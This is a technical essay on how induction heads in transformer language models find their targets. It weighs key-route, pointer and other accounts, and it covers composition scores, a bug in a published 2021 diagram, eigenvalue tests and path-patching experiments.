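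*duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* supports steps 1 and 2 of the route. GPT-2 Small has three heads in its first layer that attend to copies of the current token, and the paper shows from the weights that their output includes the positions of those copies. It then follows the position information into MLP neurons but doesn't establish whether any induction head reads it.

There is also some evidence against a pure pointer in the same model. When "turtle" followed "ninja" earlier in the prompt and the phrase is being repeated, GPT-2 Small predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99 percent probability. If we redirect the previous-token head in layer 4 so that it labels "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and double the head's output, the model predicts "pirate" with 65 percent probability and "turtle" with 26 percent. A pointer to the position after "ninja"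 would have stayed on "turtle", so the label matters a good deal here. But doubling the output makes the false label stronger than any label the head normally writes, which could have hidden a weaker signal from a pointer.

Li and colleagues also measured how the scores of one GPT-2 Small induction head vary with distance from the earlier copy of the current token. Positions within two steps of that copy scored higher on average than positions four or more steps away, and positions after it scored higher than positions before it. This appears to support the pointer account, because neighbouring positions have similar codes, so a pointer to B should also raise the scores of the tokens around B.

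A blurred label would have the same effect, though. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues describe attends mainly one position back, but also a little to the current token and the token two back. In A B C A, such a head would write a strong "A" label at position 2 and faint ones at positions 1 and 3. An induction head that matched these labels would also raise the scores of B's neighbours.

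Trained models do retrieve information by pointer on other tasks. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the content that the model will need later. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where the model will use that content. The pointer forms the query and the address forms the key, so the two match. This scheme is more general than the pointer account of induction, in which the address is B's position. The finding makes that account more credible by showing that training can produce the kind of mechanism it requires, but it isn't evidence about any induction head.

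The evidence is therefore uneven. For GPT-2, which supplies position in the stream, researchers who had looked at the model closely reported the pointer mechanism. For induction by rederived position, these studies establish that rederived position information exists, but not that an induction head uses it.

### Signals in the query that are not positions

"Through the query" and "by a pointer" are different claims, because an earlier head can change a later head's query without passing it a pointer. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes inhibition heads that do this in a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They write to the query of a later mover head and steer it away from the name that has already occurred twice. The mover head then attends to the other name and promotes it.

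For induction, the most likely alternative is a match on more than one token. Consider the sequence X A B ... Y A C ... X A. A label that records only the previous token matches B and C equally well, since both follow A. The model can favor B if the query also encodes that the token before it was X, and the key at B also encodes that the token two positions back was X. Elhage and colleagues saw two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than one token, presumably for this purpose. Olsson and colleagues state that prefix matching relies mostly on K-composition and less on Q-composition, and that more sophisticated induction heads shift information in the query as well as in the key. The masked diffusion models in *Induction in Both Directions* are an extreme case, because a blank has no token of its own to search for.

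In such a head, changing what earlier heads send to the query would lower the attention on B. Someone who had considered only two accounts would take this as evidence for the pointer. We can tell the accounts apart by varying tokens and positions independently. Adding filler at the start of the prompt shifts every position but keeps the neighbouring tokens the same. Replacing the token before the last A changes a neighbouring token without shifting any positions.

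The query could also hold B, even though the head's function is to find B, because a deep model may contain several induction heads. One of them could copy B to position 4, and a later head could then search for the token B and find it at position 2. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes something similar for a different task, in which a model has to recall which items in a text belong together. Earlier work had attributed this recall to the position of each group of items. *Mixing Mechanisms* adds a lexical mechanism, which finds the group containing the item in the question, and a reflexive mechanism, in which a pointer comes from the target and points back to it. If researchers copy a reflexive signal into a context that doesn't contain the target, retrieval fails.

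A later head that searched for B in this way would score perfectly on any measure based on attention patterns. It would need neither a label nor a position, because an earlier head would already have identified B. We would then have to ask the same questions about the earlier head.

### Labels without a previous-token head

The other half of the key-route account can fail too: the label may be in the key although no previous-token head put it there. The recurrent layers in hybrid models, which Cheng and colleagues studied, are one source. Olsson and colleagues built a simpler one on purpose. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the current key and the one before it:

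$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. At 0.5, the key at B is half B's and half A's, so a query for A matches the key at B without help from another head. Ordinary models improve suddenly during training when induction heads form. A one-layer model with smeared keys also improved this way, while an ordinary one-layer model did not, which is strong evidence that shifting the keys is sufficient for induction. So a test confirming that the key carries the previous token doesn't identify which component supplied it.

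### A bias towards recent tokens

Some influences on the score are harder to think of because nobody would design them. Farrell came across one in *'Recency bias' in an induction head* by asking what happens when A has occurred twice with different successors. The model was a two-layer attention-only transformer, and the prompts had the form A B ... A C ... A, with random tokens in between. The first A was always at position 2 and the final A at position 12, while the middle A moved from position 4 to position 10. Farrell averaged the results over 2,000 random samples for each arrangement.

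The simplest key-route account predicts a tie between B and C, because they carry the same label. B and C were about equally probable while the middle A was far from the end. When it came within four tokens of the end, C became clearly more probable and B stayed about the same. The induction head also attended more strongly to C. On sequences of random tokens with no repeats, the head still gave more weight to recent tokens, and the trend continued over 48 positions.

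An obvious alternative is a position signal, but Farrell removed the positional embeddings from the model and found the same trend. One head in the first layer might still have been passing on position in some other form, so Farrell set the outputs of seven of the eight first-layer heads to zero. The trend survived for almost any choice of the seven.

Farrell's tentative explanation is that averages shrink. A first-layer head that spreads its attention over $n$ unrelated tokens writes the average of $n$ value vectors. If the vectors have length $L$ and point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their average has a length of about

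$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The average's length is 0.71 $L$ at the second position and 0.14 $L$ at the fiftieth, a fivefold difference. The induction head's keys include these averages, so early keys differ systematically from later ones even if nothing in the model encodes position. For example, if the averaged part tends to lower the score, recent positions will score higher. One first-layer head showed much less shrinkage because it attends mostly to its own position.

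Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that even a transformer with random weights and no positional embeddings encodes position strongly, because the variance of its attention outputs shrinks as the text goes on. This signal needs no training, which makes Farrell's explanation plausible, but a direct test would be to rescale the averages to equal length and check whether the bias disappears.

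Recency can't be the main route in A B C A, where it would favour C over B, but it can add to the main route's effect. Suppose a match gives both B and C a score of 4 and recency adds 0.5 to C. C would then get about 1.65 times the weight of B, though their labels are equally good. If the right answer is always the more recent candidate in a set of test prompts, recency would make the label look more effective than it is. Removing positional embeddings is not a sufficient control, because the bias survives without them.

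### Whether the label fits

The last alternative comes from a doubt about whether the standard mechanism has enough dimensions. Induction should work for any A and any B, and a vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens. In the key-route account, the stream at position 2 has to hold both B and a label for A without interference, along with whatever else the model needs there. The induction head then has to copy B to position 4 using far fewer dimensions than the stream has. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions in its stream and 64 in each head. A small two-layer model often used for such experiments has 256 and 32.

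The mechanism is still possible. Sixteen bits can identify one of 50,000 tokens, and 32 numbers can hold far more than that. But the model decodes them with linear maps, which can't keep 50,000 tokens fully apart in 32 dimensions, so copying one token will also raise the probability of others. In a masked diffusion model, *Induction in Both Directions* reports a representative induction head whose copying ranked the right token first for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary. Several heads together may copy more accurately.

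The capacity argument leads to two hypotheses. In one, A and B occupy separate parts of the stream at position 2. The label for A can be heavily compressed without much harm, since a rough match is often enough. B needs more precision because the head has to copy enough of it to identify the token.

The other hypothesis is stranger. The previous-token head adds A to the stream with its sign reversed, so that position 2 holds "B minus A". The induction head uses this one vector as both key and value. For the match, its query and key matrices have to treat a negative A as what they are looking for. For the output, the head copies "B minus A" to position 4, where the stream already contains A. The two A's cancel and B remains:

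$$A + (B - A) = B$$

This produces the same attention pattern. If we treat the tokens as unrelated directions of equal length and scale the match to 4, the scores at the four positions are −4, 4, 0 and −4. Positions 1 and 4 score low because they contain a positive A. B gets a weight of 0.98. The previous-token head now acts through the value as well as the key, and no measurement of attention would show this.

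This version saves separate space for the label, but two copying steps have to preserve A accurately enough for it to cancel. The pointer account avoids that problem because it adds nothing at position 2 and carries only one of GPT-2's 1,024 positions. Like the others, it has to copy B through the narrow channel.

An experiment on the two-layer model with 256 dimensions compared these hypotheses with its behaviour. The prompts placed a random pair A B between stretches of ten random tokens and ended with A. For each prompt there was a control with the same tokens in shuffled order, except for the final A, so that B almost never followed A. The measure, induction strength, was the difference in the log-odds of B between the two:

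$$S = \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{original})}{1-P(B \mid \text{original})} - \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}{1-P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}$$

If the probability of B rises from 1 percent in the control to 50 percent in the original, $S$ is about 4.6. The control matters because a model may assign B a higher probability merely for having appeared somewhere in the text.

The experiment covered the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary. It used 256 sequences to measure each token's average strength as A, and another 256 to measure it as B. Induction worked for almost all tokens, so the model doesn't save space by ignoring most of the vocabulary. But it worked much better for some tokens than for others, contrary to the idea that the head copies anything equally well.

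Neither hypothesis explained the details. If A and B had separate parts of the stream and only B needed precision, the strengths should have varied more between tokens in the role of B than between tokens in the role of A, but the two spreads were similar. Over 4,096 sequences, tokens close to B in the space the model uses for its output had roughly half of B's advantage over random tokens, as we would expect if the head's copying of B is lossy. But the strength fell steeply from B to its nearest neighbour and only slightly from there to the fifteenth. Both hypotheses rely on lossy copying, which alone should produce a more gradual decline.

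These experiments measure input and output, so they are better evidence about capacity than about the route. A pointer would also have to copy B imprecisely. The similar spreads don't rule out separate storage either, because a token's strength as B also depends on how easily the model can raise that token's probability at all. The experiment does undermine the assumption that the head reads a clean "A" label and copies a clean B. The "B minus A" account may be wrong for this model, but it suggests changing the previous-token signal in the value, a test that the standard account would not suggest.

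### What each route predicts

To separate these routes, we can use path patching to replace one signal at a time with a false one. Three replacements cover most of the ground:

- Move the label "the previous token was A" from B to C in the keys.
- Change the position that earlier heads send to the query from 1 to 2, which points to C instead of B.
- Replace the value at B with the value from a prompt that has another token, D, in its place.

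The key replacement has to change only the label in the key. Under the pointer account, attention also depends on the key at B, because that key contains B's own position. If we replaced the entire key, attention could move away from B under either account, so we would learn very little.

Deleting a signal can also give a different result from replacing it with a false one. Suppose a head uses the label and the pointer together, and each adds 4 to the score of B. B then has a score of 8 and a weight of 0.999. Deleting either signal lowers the score to 4 but the weight only to 0.95, so each signal seems almost irrelevant. If we instead replace the label with a false one that adds 4 to C, the pointer still adds 4 to B, and B and C each get a weight of about 0.49.

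The table gives the predictions for the four-position example, assuming that each replacement changes only the signal named at the top of its column and that no other component compensates.

| Route | Label moved from B to C in the keys | Position in the query changed from 1 to 2 | Value at B replaced with that of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-route account | Attention moves to C | No change | Attention stays on B; the head promotes D |
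| Pointer account | No change | Attention moves to C | Attention stays on B; the head promotes D |
| Label and pointer, equally strong | Attention splits between B and C | Attention splits between B and C | Attention stays on B; the head promotes D |
| Longer match, using neighbouring tokens in both query and key | Attention to B falls | No change, provided the neighbouring token in the query stays the same | Attention stays on B; the head promotes D |
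| B itself in the query | No change | No change | Attention stays on B; the head promotes D |
| "B minus A" as key and value | Attention moves to C | No change | Attention stays on B; the head promotes D. Removing only "minus A" from the value makes A more likely as well |
| Recency from shrinking averages, as an addition to another route | The tilt towards recent tokens remains | The tilt remains | The tilt remains |

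## What attention patterns and weights can show, and where they stop

Most of the tests in that table require changing something inside the model. Researchers usually start by recording where a head attends and reading its weights, which takes less work. Elhage and colleagues relied mainly on these two kinds of evidence when they introduced the induction head in 2021. Their central example, a model with two layers of attention and no MLPs, is small enough that we can work out which rival routes each observation rules out. One of the published measurements also turned out to be wrong, so we can see how the error affected the argument.

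### Attention on repeated random tokens

The pattern first appeared on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where several second-layer heads attended to earlier copies of the token that came next. The model has learned which words tend to follow "Mrs", so on ordinary text a head might do this more crudely, by looking for any earlier word that could follow "Mrs".

Elhage and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads still attended to the token after the previous copy. Researchers now often summarise this test in one number. For a sequence of $N$ tokens given twice, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the induction score as

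$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} A_{N+j,\,j+1}$$

The token at position $N+j$ first occurred at position $j$, so the sum adds up the attention weight from position $N+j$ to position $j+1$. For A B C A B C, the score averages the weight from position 4 to position 2 and from position 5 to position 3. A score of 1 means the head put all its weight on the right position every time. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the head might put half its weight there every time or all of it for half of the tokens.

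Computing the score on random tokens rules out the cruder method, but computing it on ordinary text does not. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which presents HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention heads, computes the score on ordinary text and calls it a proxy metric.

Even on random tokens, a head could get a perfect score without matching anything, because the right position is always exactly $N-1$ places back and the head could attend at that fixed distance. A model is unlikely to learn such a head for the 1,000-token sequences in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, where the distance would be 999. The possibility is more plausible for short sequences, but varying their length rules it out with little extra work.

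The test can't separate the key-route account from the pointer account, because both put the weight on the same position for every token.

### What the architecture had already excluded

In this model, the evidence against the pointer came from the design, which keeps position vectors out of the values. Deeper models might still work out position from the causal mask and pass it on, but two layers are too few for that. First-layer heads take their values from token embeddings alone, which hold no position. Second-layer heads could read a position that the first layer had worked out, but they run in parallel with the induction head, so it can't read their output. The only remaining versions of the pointer are contrived, such as one in which the size of a first-layer attention weight encodes a distance.

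The model's depth also rules out another explanation, that the query already contains B because an earlier induction head found it. This could happen in a deep model, but here the earlier head would have to be in the first layer, where induction isn't possible.

These exclusions are strong, but they are specific to this model. GPT-2 adds position to the stream at the start and has at least 12 layers, so neither argument applies to it.

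### Composition scores

If the query can't be carrying a pointer, some first-layer head probably supplies information to the key. To find it, Elhage and colleagues compared weight matrices. Write $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the later head, as before, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for the earlier head. The second matrix takes whatever the earlier head reads at a source and gives what it writes at the destination. The score for K-composition is

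$$C_K = \frac{\lVert M\,W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product is large if the later head's key reads the directions the earlier head writes in, and zero if it reads none of them. Dividing by the two norms prevents a head from scoring highly just because its weights are large. For Q-composition we replace $M$ with its transpose, and for V-composition with the later head's own $W_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues then subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

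A stream with three directions is enough to see how this works. Let direction 1 hold the token at a position, direction 2 the label for the previous token, and direction 3 some other feature, such as whether the token starts with a capital letter. An induction head that compares the token at the destination with the label at the source has

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

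A previous-token head reads direction 1 and writes to direction 2:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\,W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All three norms are 1, so $C_K = 1$. For matrices this simple, the score is the size of the cosine between the direction written and the direction read. In three dimensions it averages 0.5 for random directions, so the pair scores 0.5 above chance. Other first-layer heads give other results:

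| What the earlier head moves | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Token into the label direction (previous-token head) | 1 | 0 |
| Capital-letter feature into the label direction | 1 | 0 |
| Token into direction 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital-letter feature into the token direction | 0 | 1 |

The composition score separates the key from the query, which no attention pattern can do. But the first two heads get the same K-composition score, although only the first supplies a useful label. The norm shows that the key reads the earlier head's output, but not what that output contains.

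### Capacity without traffic

The formula also doesn't include the attention pattern or the prompt. A head with the same $W_{OV}$ that always attended to the first token would get the same score as the previous-token head, though its labels would be useless for induction. To conclude that the label identifies the previous token, we also need to know that the earlier head attends one position back, as it mostly did in the 2021 model.

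The score is the same for texts with and without repetitions, so it measures only whether two heads could communicate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* computes such scores for every pair of heads in seven models and describes the result as "potential connectivity, not traffic".

To judge whether a score is high, we can compare it with chance. If we rotate one of the two matrices at random, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the stream. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, that corresponds to a score of about 0.036. In an untrained model of the same shape, about 2 percent of head pairs score more than two standard deviations above the chance level for K-composition. In the trained model, 55 percent do, and 34 percent score equally far below it. For Q-composition, the share above is 61 percent. An above-chance score is therefore too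 common in a trained GPT-2 to single out a pair of heads, and the weights don't rule out either the query route or the key route.

Comparing trained pairs of heads with each other is more informative. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* finds that a previous-token head in layer 4 has the highest K-composition score with each of GPT-2 Small's five induction heads. That head is therefore the first candidate to test, but the scores don't establish how much of the induction heads' attention depends on it.

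A low score is also weak evidence that two heads are unconnected. Suppose both matrices were the identity, so that the later head read everything the earlier one wrote. The score would be $\sqrt{d}/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$, which is the chance level. The score is higher when the heads concentrate on a few shared directions, so a broad connection can score the same as no connection.

### The error in the published diagram

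The 2021 paper displayed the two-layer model's composition scores in a diagram. The diagram's one prominent feature was K-composition between the previous-token head in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model had no significant Q- or V-composition and that most of its heads took no part in composition.

The diagram was wrong because of a bug in a software library. Written out in full, the numerator for K-composition is the norm of

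$$W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V$$

where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. The full product is large but has low rank, so the team had written code to handle it efficiently. For some quantities, we can move a matrix from the front of a product to the back without changing the answer. The trace and the nonzero eigenvalues both allow this, but the Frobenius norm doesn't. The code moved it anyway and computed the norm of a product such as

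$$W_K W_O W_V W_Q^\top$$

In the three-direction example, $W_Q$ reads direction 1 and $W_K$ reads direction 2, so this product is the entry of $W_{OV}$ in row 2 and column 1. The product is 1 for the previous-token head, which matches the true score, but 0 for the head that moves the capital-letter feature, where the true score is also 1.

The faulty code therefore tested for something narrower than composition, namely whether the earlier head moved the same kind of information into the key that the induction head used to build its query. The key-route account predicts this match, because the query holds a token and the label has to hold a token in a matching form. The code responded strongly to the expected circuit and filtered out other connections.

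In the corrected diagram, the link from the previous-token head is as important as before, but the model has more composition than the original diagram suggested. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the original paper's observation that some induction heads match on more than one preceding token. The key-route account still describes the main link, but it is incomplete for those two heads. Correcting the error leaves the third and fourth of the six claims intact but undermines the sixth, that nothing else contributes much.

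The error affected the scores for all three kinds of composition, so they no longer supported the original statement that Q- and V-composition were insignificant. Elhage and colleagues had separate evidence about V-composition, though. They had saved all the attention patterns and rerun the model with those patterns fixed. In one rerun, they added to the stream only what each head would write if it read bare embeddings. In the next, they let the second-layer heads also copy what the first-layer heads had written. The loss improved only slightly, so V-composition mattered little. This is also some evidence against the "B minus A" account, in which the induction head copies part of the previous-token head's output, though an average over ordinary text could hide an effect on induction. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the procedure cannot test Q- or K-composition because it holds the patterns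 fixed.

A diagram with one clean link between the expected heads looks like a success, and the bug made the link cleaner than it really was. The diagram's agreement with the expected story didn't reveal the bug, because the faulty quantity nearly restated that story. One way to expose the bug was to test a case where the story and the correct formula disagree, such as the capital-letter head. Another was to multiply out a few small matrices in full and compare the result with the fast method. The code for *The Communication Map of a Transformer* includes a check of this kind, comparing its matrices with those of a separate library when it loads a model to catch any that are transposed.

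The same problem arises when researchers choose between measures. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score and that routine preprocessing of the weights changes it substantially. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strength of each direction and sums the squared cosines of the angles between the space one head writes to and the space another reads from. In a two-layer attention-only model, it gives high values to the links from both main previous-token heads to the top induction head, while the composition score shows only one of these links clearly.

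The objections are sound, but the comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer the new measure partly because it shows the known circuits more clearly, and the faulty quantity of 2021 would also have counted as an improvement by that standard. The disagreement between the two measures is still useful to know about because it appears among the highest-ranked pairs, from which a researcher would pick candidates. Their K-composition rankings have a correlation of 0.84 over all head pairs in GPT-2 Small, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3 percent of either measure.

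A coding mistake can also distort results more than the one in 2021 did. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive way of removing single heads from GPT-2 Small with a corrected one, which acts before the output matrix mixes the heads together. On a copying task, the effects of the 144 heads under the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

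### Eigenvalues and the charge of circularity

A composition score is the same whether the later head seeks the label or avoids it. To check that an induction head looks for a matching label, Elhage and colleagues examined the full path from tokens to attention score:

$$T = W_E^\top M\,W_{OV} W_E$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. $T$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is how much the path raises the score between a destination holding $a$ and a source preceded by $b$. If the key-route account is right, the diagonal entries, where $a$ and $b$ are the same token, should be large and positive.

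With 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" summarises it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, the combination matches itself. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The paper applies the same test to copying, using the matrix that connects the token a head attends to with the tokens whose probability it raises. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both tests.

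This test rules out more accounts than the composition score does. A head that passed on the capital-letter feature would not be expected to produce a matrix that matches tokens with themselves. But the "B minus A" account also passes the test. In that account, the previous-token head reverses the sign of A and the induction head's matrices reverse it back, so the whole path is positive.

Positive eigenvalues also don't guarantee that every token matches itself, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough for a counterexample:

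$$T = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are both positive (1 and 2), but the first token's score with itself is −1, so a head with this matrix would avoid the position after an earlier copy of that token. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so they show that tokens match themselves only on average. Elhage and colleagues treat the eigenvalue test as strong evidence but not proof.

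The team picked these heads because their K-composition was larger than chance, then examined the K-composition term and found that it supported the theory. They argue that this isn't circular, because selecting heads for a large term gives no reason to expect a positive one. I think they are right. Multiplying $M$ by −1 changes the sign of every eigenvalue but not the composition score, so a head chosen for its score alone could have failed the test.

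The reply still holds despite the bug, although the bug made the selection more similar to the test. Leaving aside the embedding, the matrix whose norm the faulty code computed has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the matrix in the test, so the code favoured heads for which those eigenvalues could be large. It still did not favour positive eigenvalues over negative ones, because a norm does not depend on sign.

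The eigenvalue test supports the fifth claim, that the label carries the token's identity, as strongly as evidence from weights can. It doesn't establish how much of the score on a given prompt comes from this path, because other paths also contribute to it.

### Attention weights as explanations

Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute over the limits of attention patterns in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Early studies used attention weights as a guide to which words mattered for a model's output. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. The same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often changed little, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined the prediction.

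Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter answered by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. An attention pattern can be plausible without being faithful. Kadem and Zheng still consider patterns useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the model.

That dispute was mostly about whether the attended token affects the output. To establish a route, we also need to know why the head attended to that token, and an accurate attention pattern can mislead us about this. Elhage and colleagues observe that an induction head's pattern often explains the model's prediction quite well, because the head attended to B and the model predicted B. But in the four-position example, the first A determines where the head attends, since the label at B would no longer match if we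 changed that token. The first A gets a weight of only 0.017, so ranking tokens by attention would put it among the least important.

Some researchers use gradients instead, which measure how much the output changes with a small change in each input. Elhage and colleagues warn that this can fail for the same head. When a head attends confidently, its softmax is saturated, so a small change in the key hardly changes the weight. If $A$ is the weight on B and $s$ is its score, then

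$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial s} = A(1 - A)$$

Suppose the label gives B a score of 8 and the other three positions score 0. The weight on B is 0.999 and the gradient is about 0.001. From the gradient, we would predict that removing the label lowers the weight by 8 × 0.001, or 0.008. The weight actually falls to 0.25, a drop about 90 times larger than predicted. As the weight on B approaches 1, the gradient shrinks, so the label looks less important even though the head relies on it more. We can avoid this particular problem by measuring the score before the softmax, since the score changes in proportion to the key.

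Even a sharply focused attention pattern may have little effect on the output. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that compare the columns of a table. The researchers measured each head's focus by the scaled entropy of its attention, where lower values mean sharper focus, and then removed heads one at a time.

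Two heads in the first layer were equally focused, with an entropy of 0.22, on a task where the model had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ from three columns. Removing one had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of removing any other head in any layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. On a second task with 50 columns, their entropies were close, at 0.24 and 0.22, and the head that mattered in the first task was again the only one in that layer that mattered much.

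The result shows that focused attention isn't enough to make a head important. It doesn't show that two heads with the same attention pattern can differ in importance, because entropy measures how sharply a head attends, not where. If removing a head changes nothing, another part of the model may be able to do its job. The evidence also comes from two artificial datasets, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

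### How the 2022 paper graded its evidence

Olsson and colleagues made a broader claim than the 2021 paper, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They examined 34 models and graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
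| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The word "causal" refers to ablations. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from the small models one at a time, more than 50,000 times, and call this by far their strongest evidence. They had no ablations for the large models, partly because the computation required grows faster than model size, so they relied mainly on timing. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. They raise the most serious alternative explanation themselves, which is that other heads that depend on composition might form in the same period and account for much of the in-context learning.

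Even the causal results need some care, because the score used for in-context learning can rise when the model gets worse. The score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to contribute.

These grades concern what induction heads do for the output, not how the heads find their targets. The 2022 paper takes its account of the route from the 2021 weight analysis, which covered a single small model, and reports a different route for GPT-2. A reader who remembers only the grade "strong, causal" could easily apply it to the key-route account, which the ablations never tested.

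Later measurements also support the caution about size. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures how much repeating a random sequence helps a model predict it, and how much of that benefit disappears when the outputs of the model's five strongest induction heads, chosen by their behaviour, are replaced with their averages. The replacement removed 61 percent of the benefit in GPT-2 Small, 5 percent in GPT-2 Medium and 4 percent in GPT-2 Large. Replacing a wider group of 47 heads in GPT-2 Medium, including the original five, removed 93 percent, compared with 2 percent for random groups of the same size. The five heads may well do induction in the intact model, with others able to take over. But in GPT-2 Medium, removing only the heads with the clearest pattern would have wrongly suggested that induction heads hardly matter.

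## Intervening on the key, the query and the value separately

Removing a head shows whether the model depends on it, but not which route its output takes. Suppose we remove the previous-token head and the induction head stops attending to B. The removal cuts off all of the previous-token head's routes at once. It changes the induction head's key and value at B, its query at the second A (where the stream had held the label "the previous token was C"), and the input of any head in the layers between the two. The lost attention fits the key-route account, but it would also fit a head that matches on two tokens and needs a label in its query.

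The previous-token head could also affect the prediction without going through the induction head. To test this in their two-layer model, Singh and colleagues removed the outputs of the first-layer heads while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, to 99.98 percent, so the first-layer heads contributed almost nothing except through the second layer. The same model had three previous-token heads, and each could keep at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance without the other two. In such a model, removing one previous-token head might change little even if the key-route account is right.

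### Path patching, step by step

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for every later component, while path patching replaces it for only one chosen component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace connections between attention heads. The sender is the earlier head, and the receiver is one input of a later head. A test of the key route in A B C A uses the previous-token head as the sender and the induction head's key at position 2 as the receiver.

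1. Run the model on the original prompt, A B C A, and store all activations.
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, such as D B C A, and store those too. At position 2, the previous-token head now writes "the previous token was D".
3. Recompute the receiver with the sender's counterfactual output. If $x_2$ is the original stream at position 2, $u_2$ the sender's original contribution and $u_2'$ the new one, the new key is

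$$k_2' = W_K\,(x_2 - u_2 + u_2')$$

4. During this step, hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that the replacement can't reach the receiver through a third head.
5. Run the original prompt again with $k_2'$ in place of the old key. The value at position 2, the query at position 4 and all other heads' inputs from the sender keep their original form. Everything after the receiver runs normally.
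6. Measure the change.

If we ignore layer normalisation, the key changes by $W_K(u_2' - u_2)$. The score between positions 4 and 2 is a sum of four terms, and this replacement affects only the two that contain $u_2$. Patching the query would affect the two that contain $u_4$. One term contains both, which complicates the analysis if the head uses the two signals together.

To work out what each account predicts, we assume that the signal the model uses adds 4 to the score of the position it picks out, and that nothing else affects the scores. In the pointer account, the sender is the duplicate-token head and the receiver is the induction head's query at position 4. We also assume that the duplicate-token head writes nothing when it finds no earlier copy.

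| Signal replaced | Counterfactual prompt | Key-route account | Pointer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the key at position 2 | D B C A | Weight on B falls from 0.95 to 0.25 | Weight on B stays at 0.95 |
| Position in the query at position 4 | D B C A | Weight on B stays at 0.95 | Weight on B falls from 0.95 to 0.25 |
| Labels in the keys at positions 2 and 3 | B A C A | C gets 0.95 | B keeps 0.95 |
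| Position in the query at position 4 | B A C A | B keeps 0.95 | C gets 0.95 |

The prompt B A C A, which only swaps the first two tokens, gives a more convincing test than D B C A. In B A C A, the token after the first A is C, so both the label and the pointer pick out C. If the patch merely damages the induction head, its attention may leave B, but there is no particular reason to expect it to move to C.

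### What each choice decides

A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Using an Italian translation of the original prompt would show where the model handles the language.

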